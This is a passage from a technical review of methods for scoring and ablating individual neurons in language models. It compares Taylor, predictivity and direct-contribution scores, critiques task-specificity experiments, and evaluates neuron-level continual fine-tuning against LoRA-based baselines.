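The maximum gives neurons that are *less* active for label 1 as much credit as those that are more active. The method reads activations at the positions of a soft prompt, which is 127 trainable vectors placed before the text. It takes the best position for each neuron and averages the result over five separately trained prompts. On film reviews, the best neuron in RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, predicted the sentiment with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the whole model with a trained prompt.

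A neuron can predict the label without affecting the answer. If neuron C has an activation of 1 on positive reviews and 0 on negative ones, its predictivity is 100%, but its gradient and Taylor score are zero if later layers don't use its output. Neuron D, by contrast, has an activation of 2 on every review and a gradient of −0.05, because it makes the model more likely to reply with a label word at all. Its Taylor score is 0.10, but its predictivity on a balanced dataset is only 50% because its activation never changes.

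Wang, Wen and colleagues checked that the model used their skill neurons by adding random noise to the activations. Accuracy fell much further when they started with the most predictive neurons than when they chose neurons at random. This is good evidence that predictive neurons are often useful, but it does not test zero ablation, because the damage from noise of a fixed size depends on how sensitive the loss is to the neuron, not on how large its activation was. The result also depends on the selectivity measure. When they ranked neurons by the selectivity index from *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, the top neurons mattered no more than random ones.

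The experiments cover only classification tasks on one model, and it isn't obvious how to define predictivity for translation or summarisation. The method still needs gradients, because it trains the soft prompts by backpropagation. The best neuron's accuracy on film reviews fell to 78.1% with random prompts and was 83.3% with a human-written prompt.

### Pushing the answer token directly

Yu and Ananiadou's own score measures how much a neuron raises the log-probability of the answer if the model skips all the remaining layers:

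$$\text{score}_j = \log p(y \mid r + a\,w_j) - \log p(y \mid r)$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream just before the feed-forward layer adds its output, and $p(y \mid \cdot)$ converts a vector directly into the answer's probability. Using probabilities takes the competing tokens into account. In Yu and Ananiadou's example, four tokens have logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding (3, 1, 1, 1) raises the first token's probability from 0.03 to 0.20, and adding (6, 4, 4, 4) has the same effect, although it raises that token's logit twice as much.

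Zeroing the ten highest-scoring neurons in Llama-7B cut the average probability of the right answer from 21.5% to 9.2%. This was the largest drop among the eight scoring methods compared, but none of them used gradients.

In the last layer, the simple form $a\,(u\cdot w_j)$ agrees with a signed Taylor estimate of the effect on the answer's logit, apart from the final normalisation, because no later layer can change the contribution. In earlier layers, either score can be zero when the other is not. In the chain where neuron 1 only drives neuron 2, neuron 1 has a Taylor score of 0.1 but makes no direct contribution to the answer. A neuron in layer 20 might also add 2 to the logit of "Dublin" and have a later layer cancel all of it. Its direct contribution would be 2, but its Taylor score would be zero because the gradient includes the cancellation.

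The neurons that Yu and Ananiadou selected in Llama-7B were all in layers 17 to 31, roughly the second half of the model. To find earlier neurons, they added a second score, for "query neurons", that multiplies a neuron's contribution by the input weights of a high-scoring later neuron. This score covers only the step between those two neurons, whereas backpropagation would cover the whole path from the output back to the earlier neuron.

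### HONES

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, combine direct contributions with attention heads in models that take both images and text. Their method, HONES, works in four steps:

1. Replace each attention head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer, and keep the 25 or 30 heads whose replacement hurts the task most.
2. Compute each neuron's direct push on the answer at the last token of the prompt.
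3. Disrupt the chosen heads one at a time and record how far each neuron's push falls, counting any rise as zero.
4. Average the falls over examples and heads, giving more weight to more important heads.

The vectors $u$ and $w_j$ stay fixed, so only the activation can change in step 3. If disrupting a head changes it from $a$ to $a'$, the neuron's push falls by $(a - a')(u\cdot w_j)$. This is attribution patching with $a'$ as the baseline value and a fixed direction in place of the gradient.

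HONES gives a score of zero to any neuron that responds to the current token without relying on any of the chosen heads, even if removing that neuron would badly damage the answer. It also gives zero to every neuron in a layer before the earliest chosen head, because disrupting a head can't affect earlier layers. The Taylor score can be high in both cases.

The table shows the drop in accuracy on questions about images, as a percentage of the original accuracy, after the researchers masked the top 1% of neurons.

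| Ranking | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HONES | 27.3 | 36.5 |
| QRNCA, a gradient-based method | 20.8 | 24.5 |
| Patching neurons in groups | 18.0 | 20.1 |
| Yu and Ananiadou's score | 16.5 | 19.4 |
| Direct push on the logit | 7.4 | 9.8 |
| Mean activation | 6.8 | 22.1 |
| Random | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Masking the neurons HONES selected in LLaVA lowered performance by 18.4%, averaged over four tasks, but by only 6.9% when HONES used random heads. The gradient-based method also beat both direct scores in each model. The comparison did not include the plain Taylor score.

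Some of the paper's numbers look like copying errors. On reading text in images, each of the three activation-based baselines has the same result in both models to two decimal places (10.40, 15.50 and −1.87), which is very unlikely for two different networks. The four main HONES results for Qwen also reappear exactly in a table about other datasets and smaller groups of neurons. The ranking of methods needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

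### Memory and computation

| Score | Passes per example | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor score | 1 forward, 1 backward | Correct answers |
| Activation size | 1 forward | None |
| Predictivity | 5 forward, one per soft prompt | Labels and five rounds of prompt training |
| Direct contribution | 1 forward | Correct answers |
| HONES on LLaVA | 31 forward | Correct answers and a search over 1,024 heads |

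A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the Taylor score takes roughly three times as much as scoring by activation size and a tenth as much as HONES. Wang, Hu and Jiang report that HONES takes 8.3 seconds per example on LLaVA and the gradient-based QRNCA takes 46.5. The HONES time is too short to include the search over heads, and the QRNCA time is far longer than a single backward pass should take. So HONES may be faster than QRNCA, but not than every method that uses gradients.

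Saving memory is the stronger reason to avoid gradients. A forward-only score can add each layer's activations to a running total and discard them, while backpropagation has to store intermediate values from every layer or recompute them. In Llama-2-7b, the feed-forward activations alone take up 0.7 MB per token at two bytes per value, or 1.4 GB for a text of 2,000 tokens.

The extra time is usually small. Kabakibo and colleagues needed five hours to collect activations for Llama-3.2-3B on 44 million tokens, so Taylor scores on the same text would take about fifteen hours. But at the same speed, a thousand examples of 200 tokens would take about a minute and a half for activation size and four minutes for the Taylor score.

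## Whether the selected neurons are specific to their task

Scores from one task's data identify neurons that are sensitive to that task, but only removing them can show whether they are specific to it. Researchers remove whole lists of neurons at once because the effect of removing a single neuron is too small to measure reliably.

### Removing and retraining the selected neurons

Leng and Xiong chose two datasets for each of six kinds of task. Three are classification tasks: sentiment, paraphrase detection (whether two sentences mean the same) and natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another). The other three are generation tasks: summarising, writing questions and turning structured data into text. Leng and Xiong measured accuracy on the classification tasks. For the generation tasks they used Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an output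 shares with a reference text.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-2-7b and Bloom-7b1 on the tasks together. For each dataset, they then zeroed either the top 10% of neurons or the same number of random neurons.

| Model and tasks | Intact | Random neurons zeroed | Selected neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, classification | 87.7 | 84.8 | 76.0 |
| Llama-2-7b, generation | 45.6 | 42.3 | 32.0 |
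| Bloom-7b1, classification | 85.7 | 83.9 | 76.2 |
| Bloom-7b1, generation | 43.5 | 41.1 | 30.3 |

Intervening on the selected neurons reduced performance more than intervening on random ones, on every dataset and in both models. Among the classification datasets, the largest drop was on Paws, a paraphrase dataset, where Llama's accuracy fell from 91.6 to 70.2, compared with 87.6 for random neurons. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, its accuracy fell only from 92.4 to 84.6.

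In a second test, they started from the models without this fine-tuning and trained only the selected neurons, keeping everything else frozen.

| Model and tasks | Before training | Random neurons trained | Selected neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, classification | 53.3 | 54.8 | 83.2 |
| Llama-2-7b, generation | 19.8 | 22.5 | 37.0 |
| Bloom-7b1, classification | 53.6 | 55.0 | 81.2 |
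| Bloom-7b1, generation | 19.4 | 21.0 | 34.2 |

Some of the gap between 54.8 and 83.2 probably comes from how Leng and Xiong trained the random neurons, which did strangely poorly. A tenth of Llama-2-7b's neurons have about 430 million weights, and low-rank adapters usually learn classification tasks like these with far fewer. In another experiment, Leng and Xiong trained 10% of the neurons on three classification datasets and tested the model on three others, varying how many of the trained neurons were on the test datasets' lists. With an overlap of only 10%, close to what chance would give, the model averaged 80.2 on the test datasets. Training the neurons selected for the three training datasets gave 80.7. But when they had trained random neurons on the test datasets themselves, the average was only 54.3. They describe the sampling loosely, and training on three datasets at once may have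 helped in the second experiment.

### What the random control rules out

Zeroing 35,000 neurons of any kind does some harm, and the random control measures how much. It rules out the number of neurons removed as the only cause of the damage.

Almost any ranking that favours active neurons should beat a random choice, because a typical neuron contributes very little. In Wang, Hu and Jiang's test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, masking the most active neurons did far more damage than masking random ones, even though that ranking uses no gradient. Leng and Xiong didn't compare their lists with lists based on activation size, so their results don't show that the gradient was necessary.

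They also don't describe matching the random neurons to the selected ones by layer or typical activation. A random list takes about 10% of every layer, while a ranked list might take 40% of one layer and 2% of another. The damage could then differ just because the two lists are distributed differently across layers. They don't report how much the results vary between random draws either.

The control also can't distinguish neurons specific to one task from neurons that every task needs. If a tenth of the neurons kept the model's output grammatical, zeroing them would lower the score on every dataset far more than zeroing random neurons would.

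### Damage to other tasks

Leng and Xiong tested each list of selected neurons on other tasks in Llama-2-7b, using one six-by-six matrix for the classification datasets and another for the generation datasets. In both, each list harmed performance most on its own dataset, and no other list harmed performance on that dataset as much.

Comparing lists of equal length on one dataset is more reliable than comparing one list's effects across datasets, because scores fall more easily on some datasets than on others. Zeroing random neurons lowered the Paws score by 4.0 points and the SST-2 score by only 1.2, so a list isn't necessarily specific to Paws just because zeroing its neurons lowers the Paws score more.

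Training the listed neurons instead of zeroing them produced a few exceptions to the pattern, involving two sentiment datasets on which the models already did well and two data-to-text datasets that were hard to improve. Each dataset still gained most from training its own neurons.

Leng and Xiong conclude that these tests ensure the neurons are task-specific, which is too strong. Suppose that zeroing half of a list lowers every task's score by 8 points, and zeroing the other half lowers only the score of the list's own task, by 4 points. Zeroing the whole list then lowers its own task's score by 12 points and the other tasks' scores by 8. The list passes both comparisons, although most of the drop on its own task comes from neurons that every task needs. The matrices also cover the two groups of tasks separately, so they don't show how zeroing the classification neurons affects summarisation.

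Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), measured the size of the difference. They tested five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, choosing the right name to complete a sentence, answering multiple-choice questions about coloured objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a school science test. They scored neurons on 1,000 examples per task, using integrated gradients and RelP with contrasting inputs. A task's set consisted of the neurons that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of its examples. They then zeroed each set and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task.

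Zeroing a task's own set of neurons reduced its accuracy far more than zeroing another task's set. The average difference was 29.4 percentage points with integrated gradients and 26.8 with RelP. With mean ablation, the differences were slightly larger, at 36.1 and 30.7 points. The same experiment on whole attention heads and feed-forward layers gave differences of only 0.7 and 5.4 points, so tasks that share layers can still rely on different neurons within them. The sets for different tasks shared almost no neurons, except for those of the two halves of ARC.

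Large differences in the sizes of the sets complicate the comparison. In Gemma 2 2B, the integrated-gradient set for the coloured-objects task had about 6,900 neurons, while the other tasks' sets averaged about 1,200, so zeroing it would probably do more damage even if its neurons were no more specific to the task. The set for the hard half of ARC had only about 170 neurons, against an average of 2,600 for the other tasks. Zeroing those 170 still cut accuracy on the task by more than half, which is better evidence of specificity. But accuracy also fell to about chance, so the neurons might handle the answer format rather than the science.

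### When general neurons hide specific ones

Onami and colleagues compared tests of Chinese, American and Swiss law with tests of mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation in seven models. For each task, they zeroed the top 0.5% of neurons, using a signed score closer to Leng and Xiong's.

The damage was mostly limited to the task the neurons were selected for in Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B. In the two Qwen3 models, almost any list brought scores on nearly every task close to zero. Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B fell in between: their mathematics lists left the other tasks mostly intact, but most of their other lists ruined performance on every task.

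The researchers then removed from each list the neurons that were on all seven lists, and repeated the test. This time, zeroing the neurons left on each list harmed mainly that list's own task in every model. In Qwen3-8B, this took removing only 316 of the 5,529 neurons on each list. Gemma-3-12B's lists shared a larger proportion, 1,310 out of 9,338, yet they had been fairly specific even before this removal. What the shared neurons do therefore seems to matter more than how many there are. Like the "keystone neurons" that Ji and colleagues found by activation size, a few hundred can apparently disable a model completely and hide the narrower effects of the rest. Onami and colleagues don't report zeroing the shared neurons alone, which would have tested this directly.

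Their accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Qwen3-8B scored 14.2% on the Swiss law test when intact and 43.6% after they zeroed random neurons. GPT-OSS-20B scored 11% on the common-sense test, where guessing between the two options should give 50%. Its score rose to 23% when they zeroed the neurons selected for that test, and to 39% when they zeroed random neurons. As in Ji and colleagues' test, scores this far below guessing suggest that the models often gave no usable answer, so a fall to zero doesn't show that a model has forgotten the law.

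The format of the answers may also explain some of the overlap between lists. In four models, the legal lists shared many neurons with the lists for medicine and physical common sense. Onami and colleagues suggest that these neurons are important for reasoning in general, but all five tests are also multiple-choice. Mathematics and translation require written answers, and in Llama and Olmo the mathematics neurons were the ones that could be altered without harming the other tasks. Format can't be the whole explanation, because in GPT-OSS-20B the legal lists overlapped most with those for medicine and mathematics.

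Attention units dominate the lists for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, so the results for those two models are weaker evidence about feed-forward neurons.

### Specific to one task or to a family of tasks

Whether a neuron appears specific to a task depends on which other tasks the study includes. If removing a neuron harms addition but not translation or law, removing it might still harm subtraction.

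Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used 46 tasks, chosen so that each was closely related to some of the others. They grouped the tasks into four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they scored feed-forward neurons by attribution patching at the last token of the prompt, using pairs of problems that differed in one detail, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". They kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive scores for each task.

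Neuron lists for tasks in the same domain had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The researchers then ran the model on one task while giving the neurons on another task's list the activations they would have on the contrasting problem. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 when they didn't. Because the test leaves out the list's own task, quirks of a single dataset can't explain the result.

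| Domain of the list | Number of tasks | Fall on other tasks in the domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. Formal reasoning accounts for about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs, so it raises the overall average. If each domain had equal weight, the average same-domain fall would be about 19 points.

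Shared vocabulary could produce a similar pattern, since physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention people. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a much weaker model that can represent these words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. GPT-2's neuron lists separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

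The size of the effects depends heavily on how the neurons are ablated. Replacing their activations with those from a contrasting problem pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, whereas zeroing the same neurons lowered it by 6.2. Zeroing formal-reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on tasks in other domains by only 0.7 points, so the domains remained distinct under this ablation.

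### Longer lists are less specific

Han and colleagues also varied the list length. The overlap figures below are averages over the six models, and the accuracy drops are for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Share of neurons | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Fall within domains | Fall across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
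| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

With 0.05% of neurons selected, accuracy fell about 13 times as much within a domain as across domains, but with 5% selected it fell less than three times as much. Some of the rise in overlap is due to chance, because random lists overlap by about 2.6% at 5% and by almost nothing at 0.1%. The falls in accuracy show that the additional neurons are also less specific in their effects.

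Li and Subramani saw the same trend. With integrated gradients, the gap between a task's own set and other tasks' sets shrank from 29.4 to 18.1 points when they took the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10%.

Leng and Xiong's lists contain 10% of all neurons, twice the share in the longest lists that Han and colleagues tested. If the two sets of scores behave similarly, a core of task-specific neurons probably accounts for much of the pattern in Leng and Xiong's matrices, and most of the other neurons on each list matter to several tasks.

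### Different neurons for different questions

Li and Subramani's other main result seems to conflict with the specificity they found. The neurons in a task's set made up only 3.9% of the list for a typical example with integrated gradients, and 4.5% with RelP. Requiring a neuron to appear in 75% of examples instead of half reduced the share to below 2%, and requiring 85% reduced it to practically zero. At the original threshold, the share was 88.6% for attention heads and 78.4% for whole layers.

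Both results can hold because a few common neurons can be essential. Suppose the list for each addition problem contains 100 neurons, and four of them appear for nearly every problem while the other 96 vary with the numbers being added. If the four do something that only addition requires, and every addition problem requires it, zeroing them ruins addition without affecting other tasks. These four are specific to addition, but they are only 4% of any one list and don't include most of what the model uses to solve a particular problem.

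Averaging over a dataset hides this variation. A neuron that scores 0.01 on each of 100 questions has the same average as a neuron that scores 1.0 on one question and zero on the rest. In an extreme case, each of 1,000 questions could rely on ten neurons that no other question uses. Zeroing a list of all 10,000 neurons would then ruin the model's performance on the dataset, even though each neuron mattered to only one question. Leng and Xiong's lists of 35,000 neurons are long enough for something like this to happen.

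Testing on new questions helps rule out the possibility that each selected neuron matters to only one of the questions used for scoring, because such neurons wouldn't affect the new questions. Each neuron could still matter to only a tenth of the questions, such as those about a particular topic. Leng and Xiong don't specify whether they scored and tested neurons on different examples.

The task of choosing a name was an exception to the specificity result, because zeroing its common neurons left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani then studied the task in Gemma 2 2B using sparse-autoencoder latents instead of neurons. Zeroing the 256 latents that appeared in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, while zeroing each example's own top 10% lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. They conclude that the common latents represent the sentence template and that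 the latents that pick out the name differ from example to example. The second ablation removed at least four times as many latents, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

The 4% figure probably makes neurons look less consistent than they are. Gemma 2 2B has 239,616 neurons, so the top 10% for one example is about 24,000, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject-verb agreement. Most of the 24,000 must have tiny scores, and their order may be close to random. The common integrated-gradient neurons for addition can make up at most 4% of a list that long. When Li and Subramani used the top 1%, this limit rose to 15%. For the hard half of ARC, however, it rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%, so the length of the list doesn't fully explain the low consistency.

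Taylor lists use a zero baseline, which keeps neurons that a contrasting input would cancel, such as many that respond to the prompt's format. The lists should therefore be more consistent between examples and less specific to their task. This would fit the general collapse that Onami and colleagues saw in the Qwen3 models, but apparently no one has compared the two kinds of baseline on the same tasks.

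### Different neurons from different methods

Li and Subramani's two scores also selected different neurons. For the same task and model, the sets from integrated gradients and RelP had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.16, which means that two sets of equal size would share about 28% of their neurons. Agreement was highest for addition, at 0.32 to 0.43. The scores differed in where they took gradients as well as in how they handled nonlinearity. RelP took its gradient at the contrasting input, while integrated gradients averaged over a path between the two inputs.

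Yet ablating either kind of set damaged its own task by a similar amount and with similar specificity. Likewise, two rather different RelP lists worked almost equally well for agreement in Pythia-1b. A successful ablation test therefore doesn't show that a list identifies a unique set of neurons for a task.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, studied this problem in neurons that predict whether a model will give a false answer. In two models with four billion parameters each, they selected neurons with a sparse probe, a classifier trained to predict the outcome from as few neurons as possible. In Gemma 3 4B, the probe picked 22 neurons across three question-answering datasets. Of these, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe had not picked. When they resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the lists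 had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.45 to 0.69. A second probe, which spreads its weight over correlated neurons, shared at most a quarter of its top neurons with the first.

A sparse probe is especially prone to this problem because it selects arbitrarily between two nearly identical neurons. The Taylor method scores each neuron separately, so two neurons with identical contributions get the same score and are both selected. Its selection can still be unstable near the cut-off, where small changes in the data determine which neurons are included.

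In the same study, Cavus and colleagues zeroed nine selected neurons, which lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large. The drop from zeroing the selected neurons was statistically significant, but the test compared accuracy with that of the intact model, not with the random control, so it doesn't show that zeroing the selected neurons did more damage than zeroing random ones.

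### Checks for a claim of specificity

Cavus and colleagues propose a short set of diagnostics as a minimum standard for claims about small groups of neurons. Some of those checks apply to gradient scores as well, and the other studies suggest several more:

1. Score neurons on one set of examples and test them on another. Report the accuracy of guessing and the model's perplexity on ordinary text, so that readers can tell a lost skill from a broken model.
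2. Match random neurons to the selected ones by number, layer and typical size of contribution. Repeat the draw several times, and compare the selected neurons with these draws directly.
3. Zero an equal number of the task's most active neurons. If they do as much harm as the high-scoring ones, the gradient has added nothing. Leng and Xiong, Li and Subramani, and Onami and colleagues all leave this out.
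4. Zero lists of equal length from several other tasks and compare the damage to the task in question. Include a related task with a different answer format and an unrelated task with the same format.
5. Zero the neurons that appear on every list separately from those that appear on only one.
6. Repeat the test with lists of several lengths, because a list that is specific at 0.1% of neurons may not be at 10%.
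7. Resample the examples, rebuild the list and report the Jaccard overlap. Cavus and colleagues treat an average below 0.7 as a warning. Report also how many individual examples each neuron matters for.
8. Repeat the selection with a second score and the removal with a second kind of ablation.

These checks can support the claim that the listed neurons are task-specific as a group. Showing that each neuron is task-specific also requires ablating small groups from the list, because a few neurons could account for the entire drop in performance.

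## Using the neurons to study generalisation and limit forgetting

A list that mixes task-specific neurons with more general ones can still be useful. Leng and Xiong used their lists to study why training on one task improves performance on another, and to decide which weights to update when a model learns several tasks in a row.

### Shared neurons and transfer

For each of the six tasks, they used one dataset for training and another for testing. They trained Llama-2-7b on either the three classification datasets or the three generation datasets, and tested it on all six test datasets. To measure how much the task-sensitive neurons overlapped, they merged the neuron lists for the three training tasks into one set, did the same for three test tasks, and computed the Jaccard overlap of the two sets.

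Merging raises the overlap that chance alone would produce. If two independent sets each contain a fraction $u$ of all neurons, their expected Jaccard overlap is about

$$\frac{u^2}{2u-u^2}=\frac{u}{2-u}$$

When each list contains 10% of the neurons, $u$ is 0.1 if the three lists in a group are identical and $1-0.9^3=0.271$ if they are independent. Chance overlap is then between 5.3% and 15.7%. The table gives the corresponding range for longer lists, next to the reported overlaps.

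| Neurons per list | Expected by chance | Classification to classification | Generation to generation | Classification to generation | Generation to classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3–15.7% | 20.8% | 21.6% | 12.9% | 11.8% |
| 30% | 17.6–48.9% | 53.9% | 52.5% | 41.6% | 40.2% |
| 50% | 33.3–77.8% | 84.5% | 82.0% | 71.5% | 69.3% |
| 70% | 53.8–94.7% | 96.2% | 94.3% | 83.5% | 81.8% |

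Overlap between tasks of the same type exceeds the chance range in every case except generation at 70%, while overlap between classification and generation is always within it. The 12.9% figure would exceed chance only if each merged set covered less than about 23% of the neurons, and Leng and Xiong don't give the sizes. The calculation also assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be selected. If all tasks draw most of their neurons from the same few layers, chance overlap is higher.

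Transfer doesn't follow overlap closely. Training on generation tasks greatly improved classification, while training on classification tasks did not improve generation, although the overlaps are almost the same (11.8% and 12.9%). Leng and Xiong suggest this is because generation is harder, and they accept that overlap doesn't guarantee transfer.

Longer lists also mean training more weights, which could improve transfer regardless of overlap. The experiment described earlier avoids this problem because they always trained 10% of the neurons and varied only the overlap. They also ran it with generation tasks. They drew the neurons at random from inside and outside the test tasks' lists.

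| Training and test tasks | Before training | 10% overlap | 100% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification to classification | 52.4 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Generation to generation | 15.3 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| Generation to classification | 52.4 | 78.2 | 79.5 |

Scores rose steadily with overlap in all three rows, so the trend is unlikely to be noise. But the effect is small, since 27.8 of the 29.8 points gained in the first row were already present at the lowest overlap.

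Sharing a task's neurons may not be the cause of the last two points. High-scoring neurons tend to be more active, and changing the weights of an active neuron changes the model's output more. Training neurons from an unrelated task's list would test this, but Leng and Xiong didn't try it.

In the same experiment, selecting neurons by their Taylor scores on the training tasks apparently added nothing to transfer beyond the overlap itself. The selected neurons, with an overlap of 20.8%, gave 80.7. Randomly drawn neurons gave 81.1 at 30% overlap, and linear interpolation between that result and their score at 10% also gives 80.7 at 20.8%.

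### Similar weights and transfer

Leng and Xiong also compared the weights of different tasks' neurons in six models, each fine-tuned on one dataset, three for classification and three for generation. In each model, they computed the cosine similarity between the weights of the training task's neurons and those of a test task's neurons. For classification, similarity was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again near the end. They interpret the rise as the point where tasks start to share knowledge.

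The similarity measure is unclear because the paper doesn't explain how to pair the weights of neurons from two different lists. A neuron on both lists has identical weights in each, so the similarity score may partly reflect how many neurons the lists share.

For each of six test datasets, they then correlated similarity with performance across the six models. The ordinary correlations run from 0.79 to 0.97 and the rank correlations from 0.71 to 0.83. With only six points, a correlation of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.98. None of the rank correlations reaches 0.886, the minimum for significance at the 5% level in an exact test.

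A bigger problem is that the six models form two groups, three trained on generation and three on classification. If the generation-trained models all have higher similarity and higher scores on a generation test than the classification-trained ones, but similarity and score are unrelated within each group, the expected rank correlation is 0.77. The six reported values average 0.78. This scenario is realistic for the generation tests, because Leng and Xiong report that classification-trained models showed neither transfer nor good similarity there. The correlations may therefore reflect only the difference between the two types of task.

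### Updating only the current task's neurons

When a model learns tasks one after another, training on a new task often worsens its performance on earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Neuron-level continual fine-tuning (NCFT) tries to limit this by updating only the neurons identified as sensitive to the current task and freezing the rest of the model. After training, the model runs as usual.

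Freezing protects earlier tasks only partly. A neuron on the lists for two tasks changes again when the model trains on the second, and tasks of the same type share more neurons than expected by chance. Training neurons that are only on the second task's list can also damage performance on the first. These neurons are seldom completely inactive on the first task, so changes to them slightly alter the model's computation on it.

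The weighted variant, W-NCFT, also adjusts the neurons at inference. It represents each task by the average of the model's last-layer vectors over 1,000 examples. It then measures the cosine similarity between the current task and every task learned so far, uses a softmax to turn these similarities into weights that add up to 1, and multiplies each task's neuron parameters by that task's weight. For similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the weights are 0.29, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21. Taken literally, the formula shrinks the parameters of a neuron that is only on the first task's list to 29% of their trained size, which should come close to switching it off. The real implementation probably rescales them somehow. The method also requires knowing which task each input belongs to.

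Leng and Xiong tested both versions on Llama-2-7b with a four-task benchmark and an eight-task one, each with the tasks in three orders. The figures are average accuracy across all tasks after training on the last one.

| Method | Four tasks | Eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 47.1 | 34.6 |
| Sequential training with LoRA | 53.8 | 47.7 |
| NCFT | 71.3 | 70.0 |
| W-NCFT | 73.3 | 72.0 |
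| O-LoRA | 76.1 | 71.6 |
| A separate model for each task | 77.2 | 84.5 |

LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices whose product it adds to each weight matrix. O-LoRA, from *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023), trains a new pair for each task. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) explains that O-LoRA adds a penalty that keeps the new update at right angles to earlier ones, so that they interfere less.

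NCFT beats ordinary sequential training by a wide margin but trails O-LoRA on both benchmarks. W-NCFT leads O-LoRA by 0.4 points on the longer benchmark, which is effectively a tie because O-LoRA's score varies by 4.5 points between task orders. O-LoRA is also no longer the strongest competitor. In *Is Parameter Collision Hindering Continual Learning in LLMs?* (2024), a successor called N-LoRA had a better average over five runs. According to *SuRe* (2025), earlier studies underestimated replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training data. Replaying the most surprising examples gave the best results on the larger benchmark from which Leng and Xiong took their eight tasks. Leng and Xiong didn't compare NCFT with replay.

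### Does it matter which neurons one trains?

NCFT may work because training fewer weights reduces forgetting, whichever weights they are, or because the Taylor score picks particularly good weights to train. Leng and Xiong can't tell which, because none of their continual-learning baselines trains randomly chosen neurons.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) included that control in *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one dataset at a time: school mathematics problems, dialogue summaries or biomedical questions. They then measured retention, the average score on three general benchmarks. The table shows their results averaged over the three models.

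| Parameters trained | Mathematics accuracy | Rouge-L, other two tasks | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 23.3 | 65.4 |
| All | 73.3 | 38.5 | 44.3 |
| Random neurons | 56.3 | 29.0 | 50.7 |
| Largest activation times weight (MathNeuro) | 70.7 | 36.5 | 51.6 |
| Largest change in weights (NeFT) | 71.6 | 38.5 | 51.5 |
| Highest Taylor score (NCFT) | 73.7 | 39.1 | 51.8 |
| Most stable activation | 75.2 | 39.5 | 55.3 |

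NCFT improved retention over full fine-tuning by 7.5 points. Training randomly chosen neurons achieved 6.4 of those points, so most of the protection seems to come from training fewer weights. The remaining 1.1 points are too few to rely on, because Wu and colleagues report NCFT's retention on the full datasets in two places, and the figures differ by 2.0 and 2.2 points in two settings where they should match.

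That comparison overstates how well training random neurons limits forgetting, though, because the model also learned much less, and a model that isn't trained at all forgets nothing. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) cites the same trade-off for LoRA, which forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less. Wu and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, and random neurons may need a higher one. A fairer test would train random neurons until they matched NCFT on the new task and then compare retention.

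The Taylor score's advantage is in how well the model learns the target task. With the same training settings, fine-tuning NCFT's neurons gave 73.7% on mathematics, slightly above full fine-tuning and far above fine-tuning random neurons. It also gave better target-task results than fine-tuning MathNeuro's selection in all nine combinations of model and dataset. MathNeuro deliberately leaves out parameters that matter for general text, and excluding useful ones may explain some of its deficit.

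The best selection method in the table uses no gradient and keeps neurons whose activation at the last token is positive and varies little between examples. These neurons contribute nearly the same amount to every input, so zero ablation may show them to be important when mean ablation would not. The method also chooses how many neurons to train, from 1% to 17% depending on the model and dataset. When Wu and colleagues had NCFT train the same number of neurons, its target-task scores came within 0.13 points of the stability method's on average and were higher in three of nine cases. The original gap in target-task scores therefore came mostly from how many neurons each method trained. Wu and colleagues don't report retention for this comparison.

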